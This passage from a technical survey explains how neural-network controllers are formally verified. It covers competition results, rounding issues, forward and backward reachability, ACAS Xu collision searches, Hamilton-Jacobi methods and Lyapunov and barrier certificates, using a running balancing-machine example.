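| Adaptive cruise control | Properties of a nonlinear cruise-control problem | 50 | 34 | 16 | 1 |
| Distribution shift | Digit recognition on sheared images | 72 | 64 | 8 | 6 |

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 units and five inputs each, is a good measure of progress. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved every instance within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. All of these properties concern one decision at a time, so proving them doesn't establish what happens to an aircraft that follows the advice.

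The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks include the plant's dynamics in the network, so a query about one step can check a condition that matters for the whole run. The certificates in cersyve must hold throughout a bounded state space rather than near a few data points. The plants are small, with two to six state variables. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the quadrotor properties. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed that benchmark, which may have helped their tool, but Vibecheck, a newcomer, evidently matched its results.

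The distribution-shift benchmark addresses unfamiliar observations directly. A generative network takes an image of a handwritten digit and a description of a distortion, and outputs the distorted image. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and checks every distortion in a small region. This is a sensible way to define "sheared images" as a set X, but a proof covers only the distortions the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

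Some verified changes are also extremely small. In MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor images, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances. The robot models in the previous section failed under much larger changes, when researchers moved the camera by a large fraction of its distance from the scene.

### Wrong answers and rounding

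The competition awards ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, lost its entire score on one text-classification benchmark because it answered 963 instances correctly and 86 incorrectly, which gave it a negative total. α,β-CROWN made one mistake, on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed and which contains problems with hidden counterexamples.

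Some wrong answers come from a tool's design. SobolBox estimates a network's output range from sampled inputs and reports a property as true if the estimate contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, and two of its answers on an image-generation benchmark received the penalty.

Ladner and colleagues also report that the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, compared with the winner's 123. This score is not evidence that ACT's claims are right, because the benchmark's designers had removed most properties with counterexamples, and a program that always answered "true" would probably have scored the same. The claims may still be right, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

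Rounding causes a more fundamental difficulty. In exact arithmetic, the balancing machine's push is never stronger than 0.7, and it equals 0.7 for every lean above 1. A computer that rounds each intermediate result may output 0.7000001 at some of those leans. That output is a counterexample to the 0.7 limit only if the limit is meant to apply to the program that runs the formula, rather than to the formula itself.

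Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found it still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none.

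The cruise-control results suggest that this happened. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, 16 of them with counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17. At least one instance must therefore have counted as proved for α,β-CROWN and violated for another tool, yet no tool received a penalty.

The new rules make the scoring reproducible, but they don't establish which answer is right near the boundary, because the reference software rounds too. Some tools account for rounding in the proof itself. PyRAT's developers, for example, say its bounds include floating-point error when it runs on an ordinary processor. An engineer can also leave a margin and prove that the push never exceeds 0.71 rather than 0.7. That protects against ordinary rounding, but not against networks built to misbehave on particular hardware, such as those of Szász and colleagues. In the longer term, the organisers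 want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that users would have to trust only the checker.

### Finding all the unsafe inputs

A verifier that refutes a property normally returns a single counterexample, but the whole set of inputs that lead to unacceptable actions would be more useful for repairing a policy. In the balancing example, the push must be at least 0.2x to stop a lean of x from growing. Suppose we want to find every lean between 0 and 6 for which the policy's push is too weak. An ordinary query might return x = 4, which doesn't show whether x = 3.6 is also a problem. Enumeration returns every lean in that range above 3.5.

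Enumerating the unsafe set exactly is harder than answering the yes-or-no query. It is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle instead of finding one. Marzari and colleagues report that on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole unsafe set. PREMAP, which combines inner and outer approximations of the set, found 90.8 per cent of it in 12.8 seconds without including any safe inputs. RF-ProVe, a statistical method, reached 90.5 per cent in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 per cent. PREMAP took longer on a harder task, Dubin's rejoin, in which one aircraft has to join another in formation. It needed 656 seconds to cover 78.7 per cent of the unsafe set.

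A method that reported only the leans from 3.75 to 6 as unsafe would find 90 per cent of the unsafe range in the example, with no false alarms. It would miss the leans from 3.5 to 3.75, which are next to the safe region and which a machine that is starting to fail would reach first. An incomplete list like this is useful for choosing new training data. Identifying which states are safe requires an outer approximation, which may label some safe states unsafe but misses no unsafe ones.

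### Comparing policies that nobody can specify

All of these queries require someone to define an acceptable output, which is often impossible. An engineer may be sure that a policy should keep data flowing smoothly through a congested network but be unable to specify the right sending rate for each situation, especially for situations that never arose in training.

In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) compare networks with one another because there is no specification to check them against. They train several networks independently on the same task and treat disagreement on unfamiliar inputs as a sign that the networks are extrapolating. For a box of out-of-distribution inputs, a verifier checks whether two networks' outputs can differ by more than δ. Repeating the query with larger and smaller values of δ narrows down the greatest possible disagreement.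 Each network's score is its average disagreement with the others. The method discards the networks with the highest scores, recalculates, and repeats until the remaining ones agree closely or only a few are left.

The three small networks from the previous section, which differ only outside the training range, illustrate this. The table gives their greatest disagreements for leans between 0 and 3, taking the actuator's limit into account.

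| Beyond x = 1, the push | Against "constant" | Against "growing" | Against "reversing" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays constant | – | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| keeps growing, up to the limit | 0.3 | – | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| shrinks and reverses | 1.4 | 1.7 | – | 1.55 |

The method would discard the network that reverses, which is also the one that pushes the machine over from x = 3. It can do this without a model of the plant or a definition of a good push.

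Amir and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Cartpole, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. In Mountain Car, it drives an underpowered car up a hill by rocking back and forth. The third task used Aurora, a learned controller that adjusts how fast a computer sends data over the internet. For each task, they trained a group of policies that all performed well in familiar conditions, although some did badly in unfamiliar ones. The policies the method selected also performed well in the unfamiliar conditions. Sampling can measure disagreement too, but only at the inputs tested, whereas the verifier's limit holds throughout the box. Verification requires many queries, since each pair of networks needs several and sixteen networks form 120 pairs.

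Networks can agree and still be wrong. If two of the three balancing networks had reversed and one had stayed constant, the method would have discarded the good one. The "constant" and "growing" networks never differ by more than 0.3 at any lean up to 6, yet the machine falls from a lean of 5.5 under either of them. Independently trained networks also share the data, the reward and usually the architecture. Several agents trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end would probably all run to the right, even if the coin were elsewhere. A small disagreement shows that chance differences in training had little effect on the action, which is a good reason to prefer one policy to another but not to trust the preferred policy.

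### Acceptable actions in an unsafe run

Even a correct specification of each action can miss what the actions do together, as in the example of the machine that falls from x = 4. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot that must not choose "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead. If each turn also moved the robot slightly forward, a policy that alternated between left and right would satisfy this property at every step and still drive into the obstacle.

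## What can reachability analysis prove about the network in its control loop?

To find out whether a series of acceptable turns ends in a crash, a verifier has to follow the robot from one decision to the next. Forward reachability does this for a whole set of starting states at once. The verifier bounds the policy's actions on that set, then applies the dynamics model to compute a set that contains every possible state at the next step. It repeats the process from each new set. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, no run from the starting set can enter that region within the steps computed.

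Suppose the balancing machine starts with a lean between 0 and 2. The push then lies between −0.7 and 0. The simplest method treats the lean and the push as separate ranges, so the largest next lean is 1.2 × 2 + 0 = 2.4 and the smallest is 1.2 × 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. Repeating this with the exact range of the push at every step gives the following sets.

| Step | Lean and push in separate ranges | True set |
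|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | −0.70 to 2.40 | 0 to 1.70 |
| 2 | −1.54 to 3.37 | 0 to 1.34 |
| 3 | −2.55 to 4.74 | 0 to 0.91 |
| 4 | −3.76 to 6.39 | 0 to 0.45 |

At step four the computed range passes 6 and the verifier raises a false alarm, although every real run is almost upright by then. The error comes from including combinations of lean and push that never occur. Within the starting set, the policy gives no push only when the lean is 0, but the value 2.4 combines no push with a lean of 2. Everett points out that some published methods assume the network could output its extreme values at every state. Each step's computed range is the input to the next step, so the error grows.

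### Keeping the action tied to the state

The linear bounds from the previous section avoid this error because they express the push in terms of the lean. For leans between 0 and 2, they show that u lies between −0.7x and −0.35x. Substituting these limits into the plant equation gives

0.5x ≤ next x ≤ 0.85x

so the next lean lies between 0 and 1.7, which is exactly right. If the verifier draws new lines for each new set, it recovers the true sets at the later steps too.

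The lower limit, −0.7x, uses the slope α = 0, which was the worst choice for bounding the push alone. The best slope for the push, α = 1, would give a lower limit of next x ≥ 1.2x − 0.7, which allows a lean of −0.7. The best lines therefore depend on the quantity being bounded, and a verifier gets tighter bounds on the next state if it treats policy and plant as one function and tunes the lines for that state. Li and colleagues compute reachable sets this way with α,β-CROWN.

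With several state variables, the verifier also has to preserve the relations among them. For example, a plant might rotate a point in the plane by 45 degrees at each step. An upright square of possible states keeps its size as it turns, but an upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide. If the verifier draws a new upright box around the previous, rotated box at every step, the box is 16 times too wide after one full turn, even though the true set is back where it started.

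Verifiers avoid this growth by using more flexible shapes. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed arrows, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. A rotation, or any other linear operation, only changes the centre and the arrows, so the result is exact. Leans from 0 to 2 become 1 + e, where e is between −1 and 1. After one step of the balancing machine, a standard zonotope method gives

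next x = 0.675 + 0.85e + 0.175d

where d is a second number between −1 and 1 that covers the uncertainty about the ReLU. This ranges from −0.35 to 1.7, slightly looser than the linear bounds but much tighter than separate ranges.

Real plants usually have nonlinear dynamics, such as the sine in a pendulum's equation. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval that contains the approximation error. Polynomial zonotopes can also represent curved sets, because the numbers that scale their arrows can be multiplied together. Many tools combine representations, for example linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the plant.

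If the sets are still too loose, the verifier can split the starting set and analyse each piece separately. Everett describes a method that runs random samples first to decide where to split. The range of the true outputs must include the range of the sampled outputs. The verifier therefore stops splitting any piece whose computed outputs lie inside the sampled range, since splitting it further could not tighten the overall result.

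### How far the tools get

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests such tools on neural networks in control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table gives the results for CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, but not for immrax, which solves a slightly different problem. "Decisions" is the number of times the policy chooses an action in the period covered.

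| Benchmark | State variables | Period | Decisions | Result, with computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by three tools, 0.5–3.2 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 | Three policies, each proved by three tools, 0.1–66 s |
| Simple car ("unicycle") | 4 | 10 s | 50 | Proved by three tools, 7–11 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advice | 10 s | 10 | Proved for some climb rates, refuted for others, under 0.4 s |
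| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | Proved by three tools, 0.6–4.1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | 20 | One policy proved by two tools, 67 and 825 s; another refuted by three |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Refuted by three tools, 2–7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | Proved by three tools, 3–7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by two tools, 33 and 3,466 s |
| Navigation round an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Ordinary policy proved by two tools, 135 and 412 s; robust policy by three, 2–22 s |
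| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Proved by one tool for a smaller starting set, 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Unsolved |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a benchmark is to verify. CORA proved the quadrotor benchmark, which has 12 variables, in about half a minute, but no tool proved the four-variable cart-pole benchmark in its original form. The cart-pole policy acts every 0.02 seconds, and a lot of error can build up over 500 decisions. CORA succeeded only after the starting set was shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each of the four dimensions, or 2.6 per cent of its volume.

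Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to the specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. This may not fully explain the failure, because CORA's computed set grew explosively while its simulated runs looked stable. The benchmark also leaves very little margin. At one corner of the starting set, the spacecraft starts at a speed of 0.396, and the limit there is 0.403, so a small over-approximation is enough to cause a false alarm. JuliaReach could prove the property when it halved the range of starting speeds.

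How a policy was trained strongly affected how easily the tools could verify it. The navigation benchmark includes an ordinary policy and one trained on sets of states rather than single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary policy and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary policy and 25 for the set-trained one, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. An engineer who can retrain a policy may gain more from retraining than from buying faster hardware.

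Whether a specification holds can depend on how often the policy is modelled as updating its action. In the standard version of the single pendulum, the policy updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and three tools proved that the pendulum stays in its target range from 0.5 seconds onwards. The fourth tool, immrax, models the policy as updating its action continuously. A simulated run then enters the range too late, so the same network and pendulum violate the specification.

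Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. In 2025, five tools attempted the same 12 problems and verified only one more instance than the year before (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The set of solved problems barely changed in 2026, though JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. No network in the competition has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, whereas tools that check one decision at a time have handled networks with over a hundred million parameters. The number of teams may explain some of the gap, since thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition for verifying networks outside a control loop.

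### Working backwards from failure

A forward analysis can also raise a false alarm when the true reachable set is not convex. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that passes an obstacle on one side or the other, depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle. Backward reachability starts from the obstacle and computes the states from which the policy would drive the robot into it. If none of these states is in the starting set, the robot will not hit the obstacle.

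In the balancing example, any lean above 1 produces a push of −0.7, so the next lean exceeds 6 if the current one exceeds (6 + 0.7)/1.2 = 5.58. By the same calculation, the machine falls within two steps from any lean above 5.24, within three from any lean above 4.95, and within nine from any lean above 3.98. This agrees with the earlier run from x = 4, which failed at the ninth step.

This was easy because the push is constant in that region. In general, a verifier cannot run a network in reverse, since many inputs can produce the same output. A push of −0.7, for example, could come from any lean from 1 upwards. Rober and colleagues therefore ignore the network at first and find all states from which at least one permitted action would lead to the target. For the balancing machine, with pushes between −1 and 1, these are the leans above 4.17. They then bound the network's actions over that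 region with ordinary forward methods and discard the states from which those actions cannot reach the target.

A safety proof requires an over-approximation, as with the lists of unsafe inputs, but a proof that a policy reaches a goal should use an under-approximation, since every state in it must succeed.

### Collisions in ACAS Xu

The standard safety properties for the ACAS Xu networks, which give turn advice to unmanned aircraft, do not rule out a collision because each covers only a single step of the control loop. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes ten of these properties. Property 3, for example, requires the networks to advise a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Several methods can check this, including *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022), which works backwards from a set of outputs to the inputs that produce them. But networks that satisfy the property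 can still advise the wrong turn or advise it too late, and their advice can change a second later.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked directly for collisions. They made assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range.

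Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before feeding it to a network, to avoid having to bound the networks' outputs. Each network then receives only finitely many inputs, so the verifier can run it on all the relevant ones. This works for any architecture. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 blocks by position, speed, heading and the last advice given. For each block, the program reverses the flight by one second and keeps the earlier states in which the networks would have given that advice. It repeats this until no states remain, or until one lies beyond 60,760 feet, which means it has found a path to a collision.

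The first such paths usually appeared in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system advised it to turn back. In another, a 159-second encounter, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle given to the network jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the direction to the intruder had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

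They then looked for conditions in which the system is safe. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases that the rounded system never collides. Between 950 and 1,000, they found a collision of the original system at 964.1 feet per second. The proof applies to the original networks only if the deployed system rounds its inputs in the same way. That requirement may be acceptable, since they expect rounding to degrade performance only slightly. They checked for collisions only once per second, so a complete proof would have to cover the moments in between.

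Random testing made the system look safer than it was. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant altitude. Each batch contained about 17 collisions on average, almost all with the system's own aircraft flying very slowly and the intruder flying fast. The system's own aircraft flew at no more than 452 feet per second in these collisions, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. A tester could easily have concluded that only very slow aircraft were at risk. When the altitude difference also varied, each batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, and a tester could easily have concluded that the system was safe.

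Bak and Tran took their ranges of speeds and angles from those used to train the networks, so these collisions came from rare combinations of familiar values. Their results do not give the probability of a collision in real traffic, where such combinations may be even rarer.

Some of the collisions may also have been hard to avoid, because a slow aircraft has little time to get out of the way of a fast one. The policy is clearly at fault when it turns an aircraft back into danger. In other cases, we can blame it only if we know that a better policy could have prevented the collision.

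### What the best possible controller could do

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, finds the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the system safe, rather than analysing a particular policy. It starts from a function l(x) that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the balancing machine, l(x) = 6 − |x| works well because it measures the distance to the limit. The value V(x) is the lowest value that l reaches during a run from x under the best possible control. If V(x) is negative, the machine will fall whatever the controller does.

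For a run of k + 1 steps, the value follows from the value for k steps:

V₀(x) = l(x)

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over allowed u of Vₖ(1.2x + u) }

Taking the maximum selects the best push, and taking the minimum keeps the worst moment so far. From a lean of 5.5, applying the strongest possible push at every step leads to leans of 5.6, 5.72, 5.86 and then 6.04, so V₄(5.5) = −0.04 and no controller can keep the machine safe. As k grows, the boundary converges to 5, the same limit that applied to retraining.

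The policy therefore causes the fall from x = 4, but preventing a fall from x = 5.5 would require a stronger actuator. The method can also account for a disturbance by assuming the worst one within given limits at every step.

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which engineers traditionally solve on a grid. With 100 grid points per state variable, a system with six variables needs 10¹² points, and storing one four-byte number at each takes about four terabytes. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes such methods as practically intractable beyond five dimensions, and the quadrotor in ARCH-COMP has twelve state variables.

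Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, replaced the grid with a neural network that approximates V. As *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains, training samples random states and adjusts the network to reduce how much it violates the equation at those states. The formula for V guarantees the correct value at the end of the time period, and training works gradually backwards from there. The computation required depends on how complicated the reachable set is rather than directly on the number of variables. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on a nine-dimensional problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional one with a narrow passage.

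But the result is no longer a proof, because a small average violation at sampled states does not limit the error at every other state. Near the boundary, a small error can turn a negative value into a positive one. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) notes that this error is often hard to quantify, and aims to prove that DeepReach's approximation converges to the true value everywhere. Even with such a theorem, an engineer would still need an error limit for the particular trained network. *Boundary Sampling* adds that DeepReach needs a lot of data and struggles with complex dynamics and constraints in high dimensions. A learned value function may be a very good guide to where a policy is in danger, but it has to be verified before it can be used to certify the policy.

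### Unfamiliar states and unlimited time

Forward and backward reachability, like the earlier proof by hand, cover unfamiliar states as readily as familiar ones. In practice, they are limited by the size of the starting set. In the simple car benchmark, the set is only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate, so covering a 10-by-10 area would take 40,000 separate proofs for a single narrow range of speeds and headings. At seven seconds each, the proofs would take more than three days, assuming that the policy works everywhere in the area.

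A reachability proof covers changes in the dynamics or observations only if the model includes them. The car benchmark allows for an unknown acceleration error of at most 0.0001. Larger errors widen the reachable set at every step, which makes a proof harder to find.

The time limit is harder to remove, since each round of the calculation covers only one more step. For the balancing machine, calculating twenty steps backward shows that leans above 3.57 lead to a fall. With further steps, the boundary gets closer to 3.5 but never reaches it, because a machine that starts just above 3.5 can take arbitrarily long to fall.

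No algorithm can decide for every closed loop whether it will ever become unsafe. The problem is undecidable because a closed loop containing a ReLU network can run any computer program. A number q between 0 and 1 can store a stack of bits if it is written in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. Clipping 4q − 2 to the range from 0 to 1 gives the top bit b. Then 4q − 2b − 1 removes that bit from the stack, and (q + 2c + 1)/4 adds a new bit c. ReLU units can compute all of these, and two stacks with a finite list of instructions are enough to run any program. If the plant stores the numbers between steps, and "unsafe" means that the program has stopped, a general verifier would have to predict whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

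The argument assumes numbers with unlimited digits. Real hardware has finitely many states, but usually far too many to check one by one. If the number of steps is fixed, a ReLU policy and a linear plant produce only finitely many on/off patterns, so an exact method will eventually finish. However, Bak and Tran note that this takes a lot of computation for large starting sets.

Particular systems can also be proved safe for all time, even though the general problem is undecidable. If the balancing machine's lean starts between 0 and 2, it is between 0 and 1.7 after one step. The second set lies inside the first, so every later set must lie inside the first too, and computing a single step proves safety for all time. This shortcut often fails for more complicated systems because over-approximation makes the computed sets too wide to fit inside earlier ones.

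*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead builds on an earlier proof for a vertical version of the aircraft system. That proof, which involved no neural network, established which manoeuvres keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The verifier then only has to check that each individual decision by the network selects one of those manoeuvres.

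## Can Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates give guarantees without a time limit?

Checking a single step was enough to prove that the balancing machine stays safe forever from any lean between 0 and 2, because every possible next state was also in the set of starting states. Lyapunov functions provide a systematic way to find such sets. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number, similar to an energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step from every state in a suitable region reduces this number, a run that starts in the region never leaves it. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in 1892, and engineers now train neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions.

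### A number that falls at every step

Write g(x) for the state that follows x when policy and plant act together. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues states the conditions for a box B around the target, because the verifier works on boxes. Choose a continuous function V, a level ρ and a small positive number κ. Let S be the set of states in B where V(x) < ρ, known as a sublevel set. The conditions are:

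V(x) = 0 at the target, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in B

g(x) is in B, for every x in S

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for every x in S

From any x in S, the next state is in B, and its value of V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), which is below ρ. The next state is therefore also in S, which makes S invariant. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so V shrinks to zero. Since V is continuous and zero only at the target, the state converges to the target. S therefore lies inside the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target.

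The second condition is needed because V may be small again outside the box, where nobody has checked it. A run that jumped over the edge could then have a low value of V and still be unsafe.

V = x² works as a Lyapunov function for the balancing machine. Up to a lean of 1, each step halves the lean, so V falls by 75 per cent. Above 1, each step multiplies the lean by 1.2 − 0.7/|x|, which grows with |x| and reaches 1 at |x| = 3.5. V therefore falls whenever 0 < |x| < 3.5. For |x| ≤ 3, the factor is at most 0.967, so V falls by at least 6.5 per cent per step.

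This certificate covers a range three times as wide as the training data, but it cannot be extended to the dangerous states because V rises there. At x = 4, for example, V goes from 16 to 16.81. The guaranteed decrease in V shrinks near the boundary, to about 1.2 per cent at a lean of 3.4 and 0.1 per cent at 3.49. So no single κ works for the whole range up to 3.5, but every start below 3.5 lies in a slightly smaller range that has its own κ.

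The value of κ also limits how long recovery can take. From x = 3, a fall in V of at least 6.5 per cent per step guarantees that the lean returns to the training range within 33 steps. The machine needs only nine, because V falls much faster once the lean has dropped a little.

### A boundary that no run crosses

A machine that starts at exactly 3.5 stays there, so it is safe even though V never falls. To prove safety alone, an engineer can use a barrier certificate, a function h that satisfies weaker conditions. It must be zero or positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0 must hold. A run then starts with h ≥ 0, and no step can make h negative, so the run never reaches an unsafe state.

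Let h(x) = 3.5 − |x|. For leans from 1 to 3.5, the next value of h is 4.2 − 1.2|x|, which equals 1.2h(x). For smaller leans, the next lean is at most 0.5, so the next value of h is at least 3. The next value of h is non-negative in both cases, which proves safety from every lean up to and including 3.5.

The specification itself does not make a good barrier certificate. The function 6 − |x| is positive at every lean below 6, but a lean of 5.9 leads to 6.38. Finding h therefore requires identifying the safe states from which the system stays safe.

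When time is continuous, a verifier checks a rate of change instead of a next state. In the tutorial's version, h can fall no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value per second, so it can approach zero but never cross it.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines a Lyapunov function and a barrier certificate in one function, V. V must be at most β at every starting state and at least α at every unsafe state, with α larger than β. Wherever V is at most β and the state is outside the goal, each step must reduce V by at least a fixed amount ε. V then never rises above β, so the run avoids the unsafe states. Because V has a lower limit, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the run must eventually reach the goal.

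For the balancing machine, let the goal be |x| ≤ 1 and let V = x², with β = 9 and α = 36. Outside the goal, V falls by at least 0.59 per step, with the smallest fall at x = 3. V starts at 9 or less and has to fall to 1, so the machine reaches the goal within 14 steps.

### Training a policy and its certificate together

It is easy to guess V = x² when the state is one number. For a quadrotor, researchers usually train V as a second neural network, often together with the policy. The algorithm samples states and penalises the two networks wherever V does not fall. But as with DeepReach, a low average error on samples does not prove that V falls everywhere it should.

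In counterexample-guided training, a program repeatedly searches for a state that violates the Lyapunov or barrier conditions, adds it to the training data, and retrains the networks. Mandal and colleagues also add points near each counterexample, so that the networks learn to satisfy the conditions around that state as well as at it. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier tries to prove that none exist.

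Suppose the initial claim is that V = x² falls for every lean up to 4. The search might return the counterexample x = 3.8, where the next lean is 3.86. Further training could fix this by making the policy push harder, since any push above 0.76 would reduce the lean at that point. Alternatively, the verifier could certify a smaller region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) take the second approach in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. When their verifier finds a counterexample near the edge of the region, it shrinks the region just enough to exclude that state and continues the proof. It doesn't have to recheck the pieces it has already proved, because shrinking the region only weakens the claim.

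Joint training produces a new policy with a certificate, so it doesn't directly help an engineer who cannot retrain an existing policy. It leaves fewer states outside the training data, because the algorithm can sample from the whole region in simulation, but a proof is still needed for the states between the samples.

Many projects have used dReal, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, for the final check. An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. The engineer gives it a formula that describes a violation, and if it reports that no solution exists, the certificate is valid. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) explains that solvers of this type work by narrowing intervals, so they need a bounded region. If the equations contain sines or certain smooth network units, no algorithm can determine whether a violation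 exists in an unbounded region.

Verification is also difficult near the target, where V and its change are both almost zero and a solver with limited precision can't distinguish a tiny fall from a tiny rise. Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target from the solver's search and prove convergence inside it separately, using a linear approximation of the dynamics. The two-stage method excludes a small sublevel set, less than 0.1 per cent of the certified region, and proves that runs enter it and stay there. This guarantee is good enough for most machines, although it doesn't establish convergence to a point.

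Verification that leaves out the target can miss a mistake there. Li and colleagues found that one of the networks Jiarui Wang and Mahyar Fazlyab released with a 2024 method pushes a mass with a force of 0.37 when the mass is already at rest on its target. The mass can't stay there, so no certificate can guarantee that it converges to that point.

### How large the certified regions are

Counterexample-guided training tends to fail if it starts from a poor policy, because new counterexamples appear faster than training can remove them. The two-stage method therefore begins by estimating the whole region of attraction using Zubov's theorem.

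Zubov's theorem is based on adding up the state's distance from the target over an entire run. The balancing machine's leans add up to about 23 when it starts at 3, 52 when it starts at 3.4 and 96 when it starts at 3.49. From 3.5 the total is infinite, because the machine never recovers. The theorem uses a function that maps these totals to the range from 0 to 1, so that it approaches 1 at the boundary of the true region of attraction. A network that learned this function exactly would give the true boundary.

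In the first stage, the algorithm trains V to approximate such a function. It takes some of its samples from inside the current estimate of the region and some from states where V is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely land inside the region. For a cart that balances a pole, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the box used in training. The algorithm also starts with a small box and enlarges it to include the farthest states that successful runs visit. The second stage is counterexample-guided training.

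The table compares the resulting regions with the best result from three earlier methods.

| System | State variables | Volume compared with best earlier region | Strongest check passed | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 2 | 2.3 times | Proof of convergence to a small set | 3 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 6 times | Proof of convergence to a small set | 4 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 330 times | Proof of convergence to a small set | 21 hours |
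| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 149,000 times | Search found no counterexample; proof that runs never leave one sublevel set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No earlier region | Over a million simulated runs converged | – |

Li and colleagues summarise the gains as 5 to 150,000 times, but their results include gains of only 2.3 to 4 times on some two-variable systems. The largest gain is for a region they checked by searching for counterexamples, without a proof. The largest proved gain is 330 times, for the cart-pole, compared with an earlier method that succeeded in one of five attempts.

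Comparing volumes also exaggerates the differences. In six dimensions, a region with 149,000 times the volume is about seven times as wide in each direction. Some of the gain may come from better policies rather than better certificates, since each method trained its own policy. The earlier methods also used discrete time, while the new one uses continuous time.

The improvement in speed is clearer. On the two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN needed about four seconds per proof, while dReal took from two minutes to eleven hours. Li and colleagues report a speedup of 40 to 10,000 times, though on one system it was about 30. On the cart-pole, dReal returned no answer. But α,β-CROWN's time rose from seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four. For the six-variable quadrotor, it spent 58 hours checking a very thin shell around one sublevel set. That check proves that runs can't leave the set,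 but not that they converge.

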